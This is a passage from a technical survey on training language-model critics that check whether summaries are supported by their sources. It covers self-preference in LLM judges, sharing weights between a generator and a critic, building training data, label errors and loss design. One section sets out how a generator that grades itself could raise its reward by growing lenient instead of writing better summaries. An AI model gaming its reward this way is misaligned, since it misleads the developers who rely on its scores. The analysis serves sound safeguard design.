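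Roytburg and colleagues have not explained away the medical result. Ansari and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed the judge, so their 1.22-position effect reflects both shared beliefs and favouritism, in unknown proportions. Ansari and colleagues also tested newer models, and Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep some self-preference after the control.

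Asking the model to reason at length before judging does not reliably reduce its bias toward its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, this benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour their own answers more after reasoning.

### Training one model for both jobs

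The closest test of whether writing and judging need separate weights comes from *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studies questions about images and presents a training method called PrefMind. The researchers made two copies of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained one as a generator and the other as a critic. Both copies looked at two candidate answers, exchanged critiques and judged which answer people had preferred. Human labels determined the rewards for these judgements. When the generator and the critic's revised verdict were both right, the generator wrote an improved answer, and the critic compared it with the preferred original to set the generator's reward. In a second version, a single model played both roles under different prompts.

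The shared model and the separate models judged about equally well. Averaged over seven test sets, the shared model was right 72.5% of the time in the generator's role and 74.8% in the critic's, compared with 72.7% and 76.9% for the separate models. The quality of their written answers differed much more. Over eight measures of answer quality, the separate generator improved on the untrained model by 2.43 points, and the shared model by only 0.42.

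This result gives limited support for separate weights. The comparison covers one model size, and the critics judged which answer people preferred rather than whether a source supported it. The separate generator also practised judging throughout its training, so the result doesn't support training a generator only to write. Zou and colleagues also report that, during training, the shared model's revised verdicts were less accurate than its first ones. The same was true of the separate critic, so sharing weights can't be the only cause.

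The separate generator's training gives a better sign that writing and judging compete. By default, writing made up 75% of its training objective and judging 25%. When Zou and colleagues weighted them equally, the generator's judging accuracy during training rose by about 1.5 points, but its answers improved less.

The opposing case starts from the observation that practice at judging answers helps a model answer questions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train another image model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on about 40,000 pairs of answers. The model reasoned about each pair and then chose the better answer. Ninety per cent of the reward depended on matching the labelled preference and the rest on following the output format. The training never rewarded the model for answering a question itself.

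Training raised the model's average score on two tests of judging from 62.0 to 68.1, as expected. Its average over 24 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model answers questions about images, charts and videos, also rose, from 54.4 to 57.4. The 24 include the two judging tests, but the gain is still about 2.7 points without them. When the trained model picked the best of 128 of its own attempts at each question, its results on five reasoning tasks rose by a further 13.8% on average.

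Training to answer questions made models worse at judging. Four models trained this way from the same Qwen model all judged worse than the original, with averages between 32 and 60. When Wang and colleagues then gave one of the four their critic training, its judging average rose from 57.2 to 64.9 and its overall average from 56.8 to 58.2.

So one set of weights can both answer and criticize, at least at this size, and it may matter which training comes last. This is consistent with PrefMind's results, because PrefMind's shared model had to learn both jobs at once, while LLaVA-Critic-R1 learned only one. Some of the gain in answering may have little to do with criticism, since the training rewarded the model for reasoning its way to a checkable result, and other training of that kind also makes models better at answering. The answers in these tests were mostly short enough to mark right or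 wrong, so the tests give little indication of whether a critic would still write a good long summary.

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines the jobs more tightly. Its model reads an answer to a maths or reasoning question, scores it on one criterion, gives a reason for the score, suggests a specific change and then rewrites the answer. A second model, trained separately, first writes the criteria for each answer, so the system isn't fully unified.

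A 4-billion-parameter model given the full training improved 73.5% of the answers, while a version trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%. Diagnosing the problem first evidently helps the same model to fix it. This gain depends on training all the parts together, because a version trained without the written reasons improved 60.5%, no better than the one that only rewrote.

CriticGen has a smaller advantage over models that had no such training. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, while the untuned Qwen2.5-7B improved 69.5% and made about 10.8% worse. An untuned 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral improved 73.8%. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the rewrites, so if it favours text like its own, CriticGen's scores are inflated. The original answers came from a pool of other models, so Du and colleagues tested whether one model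 can both criticise and rewrite other models' answers, but not whether it can criticise its own.

### Letting the generator grade itself in training

Suppose a developer trains a generator by reinforcement learning, and the reward is the share of its claims that a critic marks as supported. If the generator and the critic are the same weights, and training updates both the writing and the verdicts, the reward can rise in two ways. The model can write better-supported summaries, or it can become more likely to call a claim supported. If 80% of its claims have support, an accurate critic would score it 80%, but a critic that had come to accept half of the unsupported claims would score the same summaries 90%. The reward doesn't distinguish better summaries from a more lenient critic, and leniency may well be easier to learn, because one change in the verdicts raises the score of every summary.

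As a safeguard, the developer can freeze the critic, so that training changes only the generator, or reward its verdicts only when they match labels from outside the system. PrefMind uses the second method. Its critic's verdict on a new answer sets the generator's reward, but the critic is rewarded only for matching human labels. In the version where one model is both generator and critic, training it to write still changes the weights that produce its verdicts. That may be one reason its answers improved so little, although the experiment does not separate this from other explanations.

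*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared training a generator on its own scoring with training it on a separate critic's. The generator, Llama3-8B, wrote several short biographies of each person, a judge estimated the share of correct facts in each biography, and the generator then trained on the best ones. Before training, 50.96% of its facts were correct. This rose to 52.52% when the generator judged its own biographies, and to 56.26% when the judge was FenCE, a separate critic.

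The gap of 3.7 points may partly reflect FenCE's access to three search tools (Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph) rather than the value of a separate critic. The final test looked up its evidence with the same tools, so the FenCE-trained generator had learned from scores much like the ones in the test. A fairer comparison uses two runs in which the judge could consult retrieved text. The generator reached 58.45% with the untuned Llama3-8B as judge and 60.89% with FenCE, a gap of 2.4 points.

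Even that gap comes mostly from a difference in skill. FenCE began as the same Llama3-8B, and Xie and colleagues tuned it on human-labelled verdicts, which raised its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 66.4% to 74.7%. An untuned second copy would have given the same verdicts as the generator's starting version, so the benefit of separate weights was that the critic could be trained without changing the generator. The runs also don't test whether a self-scoring judge grows lenient during training, because the judge was the original, untuned model and stayed fixed while the generator trained. For now, that worry rests more on reasoning about the reward than on measurement.

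A generator can also learn to give verdicts that never serve as its training reward. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, began with a separate critic and then moved its judgements into the generator, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind of judgement, such as whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all.
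2. A critic based on Llama 2-7B learned to reproduce these labels, and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds.
3. The critic went through a training set of 150,000 instructions and answers, inserting its verdicts into the text as short marks. A search system added the passages.
4. The generator trained on the marked text by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and so learned to write answers and verdicts together.

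The developer can then discard the critic. When Self-RAG needs evidence, it retrieves several passages, writes a candidate sentence from each, marks the candidates and ranks them by a combined score:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{sentence}) + 1.0\,s_{\text{relevant}} + 1.0\,s_{\text{supported}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{useful}}$$

Here $p(\text{sentence})$ is the probability the model gives to the sentence, and each $s$ is the probability it gives to the best mark, such as "fully supported". The numbers are default weights, which the user can change without retraining the model.

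On questions that need long answers with citations, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG had a citation precision of 66.9%, which measures how often the cited passages fully support the claims. ChatGPT, given the same passages, reached 65.1%, though its citations covered more of what it wrote. Llama 2-7B, trained on the same instructions and answers but without the passages or the marks, reached 5.0%. Most of this gap could come from learning to use passages at all, but the marks also helped, since performance on these questions fell when Asai and colleagues left the support score out of the ranking.

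As Asai and colleagues raised the support weight, citation precision went up and the answers' fluency score went down, a small example of the trade-off between checking and writing. Their explanation is that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. The trade-off comes from choosing between sentences rather than a loss of writing ability, so lowering the weight restores the more fluent answers.

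Self-RAG's training does not push it towards leniency, because GPT-4's labels set the standard for its verdicts and the generator was never rewarded for a favourable one. It can still repeat a mistake or favour its own wording, since in use it judges sentences it has just written. Human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts on a small sample of its output.

### Separate prompts, weights or families

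The three kinds of separation answer different arguments, and the cheapest answers the fewest.

| Arrangement | Repeated mistakes | Self-preference | Competing training | Lenient verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, separate prompt | Catches slips | Little help | No help | No help |
| Separate weights, same starting model | Helps if the critic's training adds skill | Probably partial | Solves it | Solves it if the critic is frozen or learns from outside labels |
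| Different family | Helps if the critic is good enough | Best chance | Solves it | As for separate weights |

A separate prompt makes the model go over the summary again with a narrower question, which may be enough to catch careless errors. This requires no training and no second model. But the check uses the same weights that produced any misreading of the source, and the medical results suggest that presenting the summary as someone else's work would not remove self-preference.

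If the critic has its own weights, the developer can train it as hard as necessary without changing the generator, so training for one role no longer interferes with training for the other. Separate weights also prevent leniency, provided that the critic's rewards don't depend on how well the generator scores. Even a frozen copy of the generator would keep applying the same standard, though the generator could still learn to produce bad answers that the copy accepts. The critic doesn't need to be a whole second model, because an adapter on a shared base also keeps its training separate from the generator's.

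A critic trained from the same model as the generator may favour the generator's answers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. As they point out, this average includes models judging their own answers. But each family had two judges, and if one had shown no preference for the other's answers, averaging the two would have lowered the figure to about 0.6. Related models therefore probably favour each other's answers too. These rankings don't show whether tuning a model as a critic removes the preference, because none of the judges had been tuned that way.

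Using a critic from another model family is the obvious way to address self-preference, and such a critic is less likely to share the generator's blind spots. But an improvement isn't guaranteed. Models from different developers learn from overlapping text, and Roytburg and colleagues found that judges accepted other models' wrong answers almost as readily as their own. If the only critic available from another family is much weaker than the generator, a well-trained critic from the same family may be the better choice. Training helped FenCE, a critic with 8 billion parameters, do better on LLM-AggreFact than an untuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 72.6%.

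## Building the critic's training data

FenCE outperforms a much larger untuned model because of its training examples. Developers can get such examples by having people label claims that language models have written, having a larger language model label them, or deliberately putting errors into sound text.

| Examples | Cost | Realism | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written claims, human labels | High, since someone has to read every source | Real errors, though often from older models | Annotators disagree and make slips |
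| Errors made on purpose | A few model calls each | Only errors the developer thought of | Some edits leave the claim supported |
| Model-written claims, labels from a larger model | About one model call each | Real errors, from any generator | The larger model's own mistakes |

Three of *MiniCheck*'s developers timed themselves labelling examples and took about 1 minute 40 seconds for each. At that pace, one person would need about 390 hours to label the 14,000 examples they built for their critic. Collecting errors takes more labelling when the generator is better, because it makes fewer of them. When Oh and colleagues had a model label summaries by GPT-4-turbo, the model flagged only 6.7% of the sentences as unsupported. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 15,000 sentences to collect 1,000 unsupported ones.

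Developers can create as many deliberate errors as they want, but these may not resemble the errors that generators make. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that how a test set is built determines which errors it contains, and therefore what a score on it means. The same applies to training sets, because a critic mostly learns to catch the kinds of error they contain.

### Writing a document to fit the claim

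MiniCheck's developers wanted examples in which no single sentence of the source settles the claim. For half of their data, they took claims from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write documents around them. One claim says that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, the number of people staying there and the stadium's capacity.
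2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says a renovation doubled that.
3. GPT-4 writes a short passage that includes all these sentences but never states the conclusion. The passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further passages, each leaving out one of the sentences. Without the renovation, the reader knows only that the stadium once held 1,500, so the claim is unsupported.
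5. The developers recombine the facts into smaller claims and pair these with every passage. The passage without the renovation still supports the claim about 5,000 people, but not the claim about the capacity.

In the resulting data, two passages can share almost all their words and still need opposite verdicts on the same claim, so a critic that only matches words will do badly. To judge the full claim correctly, the critic must check both facts, and checking the capacity requires doubling 1,500.

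Step 4 often fails because the remaining text can still imply the missing fact. When GPT-4 checked the reduced passages, 53% still supported the claim. The developers discarded these passages, which would otherwise have been wrongly labeled as unsupported. The checks at the two earlier writing steps rejected only 6% and 5%.

The other half of the data starts from about 300 real news articles. The developers cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of each chunk. They then deleted one sentence at a time from a chunk and asked GPT-4 which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still supported. They also paired each summary with the article's other two chunks, which sometimes repeat the information in different words.

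Many labels were still wrong after this checking. In a sample of 40 examples from each half, the automatic labels matched the developers' agreed verdict 80% of the time for the written documents and 78% for the news articles. The developers' individual verdicts, before discussion, matched it 85% and 88% of the time. Some of the disputed cases were matters of judgement, such as whether a couple who lived in a town after their wedding had married there.

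The constructed data still made a large difference. MiniCheck's best model scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact after training on the 14,000 constructed examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. With the ANLI examples alone it scored 59.9%, and adding either half of the constructed data brought it above 71%. AlignScore, which had already trained on 4.7 million examples, rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after training on the same 14,000.

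The developers also tried a simpler approach, asking GPT-4 for a complete example in one prompt. One model trained on such data did worse than guessing on test examples that needed several sentences of evidence. The developers had built that test with their own longer procedure, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on real summaries. But it suggests that asking GPT-4 for a hard example doesn't reliably produce one.

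### Inserting errors into sound summaries

Bai and colleagues introduce errors into the summary rather than the document, so they first need a summary without errors. One model summarises a news or Wikipedia article, and a second finds the source sentences behind each summary sentence. Three models then vote on whether those source sentences are enough to support it. If the vote fails, one of the three rewrites the summary sentence, and they vote again until it passes. Bai and colleagues run the procedure with two different sets of models so that the critic doesn't just learn patterns specific to one set.

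A model then makes nine damaged copies of the summary, each with a different kind of error. Five of the edits work like this:

- It turns a forecast into a fact, so that film revenue that "should still reach" \$9 billion has "reached" it.
- It swaps details, so that a shooting that killed 10 students and 2 teachers kills 2 students and 10 teachers.
- It merges two sentences, so that a newspaper, rather than the district attorney, fails to return requests for comment.
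- It reverses the order of events, so that Disney delays its films before the Hollywood strikes end rather than after.
- It adds a detail from nowhere, such as calling a medieval nobleman's son a renowned swordsman.

The other four swap a name, a verb or a pronoun, or shorten a phrase in a way that changes its meaning, as when "in France and Italy" becomes "in France". The model has to explain each change as it makes it, so every damaged summary comes with the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and a correction, which a human annotator would otherwise have to write by hand.

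The training set has 15,660 examples from 1,263 documents. Annotators read 100 of the examples and found no problem in 78. In 11, a sentence labelled "supported" contained a factual error despite the three-model vote, and in 3 the inserted "error" was correct. The other 8 had incomplete evidence, the wrong error type or a faulty explanation.

The bigger worry is whether the training data is realistic. Bai and colleagues built a test set in the same way as the training data, but from other documents. On it, their critic based on Qwen3-8B named the right type of error (or its absence) 92.3% of the time, averaged over the types, while the best untuned model, GPT-4o, scored 64.7%. On FRANK, a collection of real summarisers' errors that people had sorted into the same types, the critic scored 38.7% and the best untuned model 32.7%. FRANK's scoring is harsh on every model, because a summary can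 contain several errors and the models usually name one, but the critic's lead also shrank, from 28 points to 6.

Which model inserts the errors seems to matter less. When DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted them instead of GPT-4o and Claude, the critic's score fell to 81.5%. The new errors were evidently harder for other models too, since the score of o3, an untuned OpenAI model, fell further, from 60.8% to 45.3%.

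In another, more troubling experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples but told it only whether each summary contained an error. On their own test set, its balanced accuracy at spotting damaged summaries rose from 51.2% to 82.7%. On six outside test sets with human labels, its average score (macro-F1, which also weights the two verdicts equally) fell from 73.6% to 69.9%. The model had become good at spotting inserted errors but slightly worse at spotting real ones. When the training data also included the evidence, error types and explanations, the outside average rose to 83.7%, so the annotations mattered as much as the errors.

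A developer can also mix naturally occurring errors with deliberate ones. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses ordinary model-written summaries, which reflect how often each kind of error occurs in practice. It adds summaries that GPT-4 wrote with deliberate, subtle errors, to cover kinds of error that the ordinary summaries might lack.

### Labels from a larger model

A developer can use real errors without paying annotators by having a larger model label them. For their dataset, FineSumFact, Oh and colleagues collected 10,877 documents, ranging from news and government reports to everyday conversations. To get a wide range of mistakes, they had ten models summarise the documents, from small summarisers such as BART to GPT-4-turbo. Llama-3-70B then gave every summary sentence a reason and a label, which was either an error category or "no error". This produced 102,640 labelled summaries.

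The critic trained on these labels had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on single sentences. The same model, Llama-3-8B, reached 69.8% when trained on 5,853 human-labelled summaries, even though those came from the same collections as the test summaries. The machine labels also included reasons and error types, which the human labels lacked, but this explains little of the gap. When Oh and colleagues trained the critic on the machine verdicts alone, it still scored above 71.9%. The larger number of examples was probably the main advantage.

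One estimate is that five machine labels are worth about one human label, because a quarter of the machine-labelled data beat the human-labelled set. This ratio is very rough, since a quarter of the data gave a score of 71.6% but half gave only 69.4%. If doubling the data can lower the score by about two points, a lead of 3.6 points over human labels isn't very secure either.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result partly to the unreliability of human labels. In every dataset for which they report agreement between annotators, it was below 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two doctors labelling summaries of medical papers reached 0.11, and two attorneys labelling summaries of US bills reached 0.17. This measure tends to be low when errors are rare, as they were in those two datasets, so the experts may have agreed more than these scores suggest.

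### Critiques that have to match a human label

Xie and colleagues combined human labels with machine-written critiques to train FenCE. They started from eight public datasets in which people had judged model-written claims, and asked Llama3-70B-chat to write a critique and a verdict for each claim, up to ten times. They kept a critique if its verdict matched the human label, and dropped the example if none of the attempts matched. This left critiques for 77.2% of the examples.

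One claim said that conservationists were calling for a national project to protect forests in Wales. The article says conservationists consider commercial forests bad for wildlife, but it doesn't mention any such call. The human label was "non-factual". The critique explained what the article did and didn't contain, and gave the verdict "unverified".

A matching verdict is weaker evidence that a critique is sound than it seems, because the model had ten attempts. If the model called an unsupported claim supported nine times out of ten, it would still produce at least one critique with the right verdict in ten attempts about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Most of the human labels also didn't separate contradicted claims from unverified ones, so they couldn't be used to check the model's choice between the two. Xie and colleagues read 45 of the critiques and found 43 accurate, which is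 reassuring, but the sample is small.

Xie and colleagues also gathered more documents, since most of the datasets drew only on news or Wikipedia. The model wrote queries for the three search tools, then judged the claim against the results. They added the new documents if this verdict matched the original human label, as it did for 54.1% of the examples. For a claim that gave the wrong birth year for the actor Chadwick Boseman, the tools returned a short database entry as well as full biographies, so FenCE's training data included the same fact in several formats.

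This step assumes that a search will find more support for a supported claim and none for an unsupported one, which confuses support with truth. An article that dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923 supports a claim with that date, but a search would return documents that say 1932, and the filter would reject them. It would also reject documents that confirm a true claim missing from the original source. The added documents are therefore mostly for claims that are both supported and true or both unsupported and false, so they do little to train the critic to distinguish support from truth.

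Xie and colleagues tested each addition on LLM-AggreFact, which then had ten datasets. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and the result on one of the ten, WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia claims with the web pages they cite.

| FenCE's training data | Average | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned Llama3-8B-chat) | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| Human labels only | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Labels and critiques | 73.7% | 71.7% |
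| Labels, critiques and added documents | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The scores come from a 2024 model, but the comparison is still useful. Human labels alone gave 5.4 of the 8.3 points gained, critiques added 1.9, and the extra documents added 1.0. Adding critiques also meant dropping the examples for which the model couldn't write a matching critique. Xie and colleagues don't report a run on the filtered examples without critiques, so the 1.9 points could come from the critiques, from cleaner labels, or from both.

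### When the human labels are wrong

The WiCE results suggest that cleaner labels mattered. Plain tuning raised the average score by 5.4 points but lowered the WiCE score by half a point. Xie and colleagues suspect that some of their training sets counted partly supported claims as factual. In WiCE, 54.7% of the claims are only partly supported, and the benchmark counts these as unsupported.

Suppose a summary of the earlier drug trial says that it "enrolled 412 adults at three hospitals", and the source gives the number of adults but doesn't mention hospitals. An annotator might decide this is close enough and label the sentence supported. After enough examples like this, the critic learns to accept claims that are mostly supported, even though it is meant to catch a single wrong dose or date. Llama3-70B-chat's output would often have noted the missing hospitals and labeled the claim unverified.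 If this happened in all ten tries, the example would be dropped from the training set.

Xie and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the results are consistent with it. The critiques and added documents together raised the WiCE score by 11.4 points, which accounts for about two fifths of their effect on the ten-dataset average. MiniCheck's method avoids the problem because removing the evidence for one fact makes the whole claim unsupported. Developers who combine existing datasets should check how each one labels partially supported claims, then relabel or drop the examples that follow a looser rule.

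Plain mistakes are common too. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either answer. The original label was wrong for 16.9% of the examples from a set of news summaries and 21.2% of those from BEGIN, a set of dialogues. Both datasets were sources for FenCE's training data. In one BEGIN example, the source says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" had been marked as inconsistent. The other two datasets had error rates of 8.1% and 6.2%. The real rates may be higher, since the experts didn't check labels that the models agreed with.

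Nahum and colleagues then removed or reversed the training labels that the models confidently disputed, which improved tuned models by up to 4%. When the models were more than 95% confident, the experts sided with them over two thirds of the time. Removing the disputed labels is therefore safer than reversing them all, which would make a good number of correct labels wrong. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that real labelling errors look more like correct examples than randomly changed labels do, so simulated errors are a poor test of these methods.

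### What the critic inherits from its labeller

Oh and colleagues expect that a critic trained on a larger model's labels may not surpass that model. Their critic scored 3.9 points below Llama-3-70B, which scored 77.3%. But this isn't a strict limit, because FenCE outscored Llama3-70B-chat, the larger model that wrote its critiques. It could do this because it learned from critiques selected using human labels.

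Another way to get better labels is to give the labeller an easier task than the critic will have. In MiniCheck's procedure, GPT-4 judged one fact at a time against a few sentences, rather than a difficult claim against a long passage. The developers then worked out the verdict on the full claim from those answers.

A labeller's random mistakes do limited harm because the critic also trains on many correctly labelled examples. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If the labeller always accepts "the drug reduced pain by 18%" when the placebo group also improved, the critic will learn to accept such claims, and more labels from the same model will only reinforce the error. The labeller may also miss more errors in text from its own model family. Llama-2 was one of the ten summarisers in FineSumFact, and Llama-3 labelled all the summaries. Oh and colleagues didn't test whether this affected the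 labels, but a developer could avoid the possible bias by choosing a labeller from a different family than the summarisers.

The critic also inherits gaps in its training labels. Llama-3-70B rarely labelled anything as a coreference error, such as a "he" that refers to the wrong man. When Oh and colleagues tested their critic on real errors from FRANK, it used that category only once, and wrongly. Constructed examples are a good way to fill this gap, and Bai and colleagues made 2,889 of them for coreference errors.

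FenCE's filtering dropped more than a fifth of the examples because the larger model never reached the same verdict as the human annotators. Some of these had bad labels, but others were presumably difficult claims that the annotators had judged correctly. Training on those claims could teach a critic to judge cases that the larger model gets wrong, so it would be worth having a person read some of the dropped examples before discarding them all.

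### Checks before training

Constructed datasets contain many near-duplicates. Each summary in InFi-Check's data appears in up to ten versions, and one MiniCheck claim can appear with many passages. The repetition is deliberate, but if versions of the same example are in both the training set and the set used to monitor training, the critic will look better than it is. Dividing the data by source document prevents this by keeping everything built from one article together. Exact duplicates with conflicting labels are mistakes, and a short script can find them.

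The balance between correct and incorrect examples needs checking for each kind of source as well as overall. In FineSumFact, the labeller flagged about 18% of all sentences, but only 5% of those summarising government reports and 33% of those summarising everyday conversations. A critic could learn to assume that summaries of reports are usually correct. Sampling so that each kind of document has a similar share of errors would remove this cue. Incorrect examples can also outnumber correct ones overall, as in InFi-Check, where only 22% of examples are free of errors.

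Length can also reveal the verdict. Deleting a sentence shortens a document, and adding an invented detail lengthens a summary. In MiniCheck's written documents, supported examples were slightly longer, as expected, with a median of 182 words against 171 for unsupported ones. In the news half, the medians were 162 and 161. A good way to look for such cues is to train a simple classifier on the claims without their sources. If it does much better than chance, the wording or length is revealing the verdict. Bai and colleagues ran a looser version of this test, in which they gave Longformer, a small text classifier, both the document and the summary. It scored 25.7% on seven categories, where guessing would give 14.3%, so shallow patterns explain little of their critic's success.

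Overlap with the test set is easy to miss when the training data comes from datasets that share material. FenCE was trained on three datasets, XSum Hallucination, QAGS and FRANK, that also contributed to the news-summary portion of LLM-AggreFact. With plain tuning, its scores on the two news-summary sets rose by 12.3 and 15.2 points, while its scores on the other eight sets rose by an average of 3.3. The larger gains may have come from test summaries that were also in the training data, or training on news summaries may help a critic check other news summaries. A developer can rule out the first explanation by removing any source articles and claims from the training set that also appear in the test set.

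Finally, someone should read a sample by hand, judging each example before looking at its label. A hundred examples would take just under three hours at the pace of MiniCheck's developers. If 20 labels were wrong, the true error rate would probably be somewhere between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to decide whether the data needs more work. The sample should cover every source and verdict, but a small group gives only a rough estimate of its error rate. Xie and colleagues read 15 critiques for each verdict and found no mistakes in one group, but the true error rate for that verdict could still be as high as 18%.

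## Choosing what the critic outputs and how it is trained

Bai and colleagues found that adding explanations to the training data improved their critic's judgments as well as enabling it to explain them. How much a critic writes can therefore affect its accuracy as well as its running cost. The table shows what four designs might return for one claim from the trial summary, "Two of the treated patients withdrew."

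| Output | Example | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 that the source supports the claim | None |
| Label | "Unsupported" | One or a few |
| Reasoning, then a label | "Two patients withdrew. Both were on placebo. The claim says they were treated. Unsupported." | Tens to hundreds |
| Full critique | The verdict, the quoted evidence and a corrected sentence | Tens to hundreds |

A language model can read a whole source in one pass through its layers, but it needs a further pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so writing accounts for much of the delay. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, found that a 31-billion-parameter model that returns only probabilities took 58 milliseconds per question on average. The average rose to about two seconds when they had it write up to 512 tokens of reasoning on half of the questions.

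A probability lets the user choose the cut-off or send the least certain claims to a reviewer, but it doesn't show which detail is wrong. A label is a probability with the cut-off already applied, so it carries less information for about the same compute, although a three-way label at least shows whether the generator should correct a claim or find a source for it. Reasoning shows which facts the critic compared. It can run to hundreds of tokens, and because its purpose is to reach a verdict, it may ramble or leave out the quotation a reader needs. Of the four, only a full critique is designed to explain what to change, and it takes the most compute if the critic also reasons before writing it.

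### Training on the label

A critic that returns a probability or a label usually trains on *cross-entropy*, which penalises it for giving the right verdict a low probability. With two verdicts, the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the critic gives to "supported", $y$ is 1 if the training label is "supported" and 0 if it is "unsupported", and log is the natural logarithm. The withdrawal claim is unsupported, so $y$ is 0. A critic that gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples.

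With more than two verdicts, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{k} y_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the critic's probability for verdict $k$ and $y_k$ is the target for it. The targets can be fractions. If two of three annotators called a claim contradicted and the third called it unverified, the targets could be 2/3 and 1/3, so the critic would learn that the case is debatable.

### Training on a critique and a label

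A critic that explains itself has to learn the text as well. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, present an 8-billion-parameter critic that writes an explanation and then a verdict. The probability of producing a particular explanation and verdict is

$$P(e, y \mid d, c) = P(e \mid d, c)\; P(y \mid d, c, e)$$

where $d$ is the evidence document, $c$ the claim, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the verdict. The last factor is the reason for putting the explanation first, because the verdict can then depend on what the critic has just written. If the verdict came first, the explanation could only justify a decision the critic had already made.

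Supervised fine-tuning raises this probability for the example explanations and verdicts. Since the model writes one token at a time, the loss is a sum over tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid d, c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ make up the explanation followed by the verdict, and each term penalises the model for giving the correct next token a low probability.

Every token counts equally in this sum, so a long explanation can contribute far more to the loss than the verdict does. Suppose the explanation has 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 each, for a total of 75, and the verdict is one token. If the critic gives the right verdict a probability of 0.1, the total loss is 77.3. Raising that probability to 0.9 turns a wrong verdict into a right one but lowers the total by only about 3%, to 75.1. The critic could get the same reduction by predicting the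 explanation's wording slightly better, with a loss of 0.485 per token instead of 0.5. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens doesn't help, because it shrinks both parts by the same factor.

One remedy is to average the loss within each part of the output before adding the parts:

$$L = \lambda_e \cdot \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \ell_i \;+\; \lambda_y \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y} \ell_i$$

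Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$, $E$ and $Y$ are the sets of explanation and verdict tokens, $|E|$ and $|Y|$ are their sizes, and $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_y$ are weights the developer chooses. With both weights set to 1, correcting the verdict in the example lowers the loss from 2.8 to 0.6. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, use a longer version of this formula to train a model that screens prompts for harmful requests. They found that the exact weights mattered little, and that most of the benefit came from averaging the loss over each part separately. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, changes the weights during training, emphasising the reasoning early on and then lowering its weight towards the answer's.

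The problem is somewhat smaller than the arithmetic implies, because a few words of the explanation largely determine the verdict. Once a critic has written "both patients were in the placebo group", for example, its verdict is nearly settled. Learning those words therefore improves the verdict. But they are also a small share of the text, and neither remedy gives them more weight than the filler around them.

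### Whether reasoning first improves the verdict

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch's *ThinknCheck* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of checking with and without reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini write its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples from the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, and kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the human label. They then tuned two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, on those examples. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact's test portion and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that neither copy had trained on.

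| Version of Gemma 3 | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, answering directly | 55.7% | not reported |
| Untuned, told to reason first | 51.4% | not reported |
| Tuned on verdicts only | 57.5% | 21.7% |
| Tuned on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1% | 64.7% |

Asking the untuned model to reason made it worse, but training it to reason added more than 20 points. A small model evidently needs examples of useful reasoning, not just an instruction to reason.

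The 20.6-point gap is probably inflated, because the verdict-only copy did suspiciously badly. Its 21.7% on SciFact is far below chance, so it was either consistently wrong or often failed to give a usable answer. Training on 24,100 relevant examples also raised its LLM-AggreFact score by less than 2 points. Other critics learn well without writing reasoning. For example, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact.

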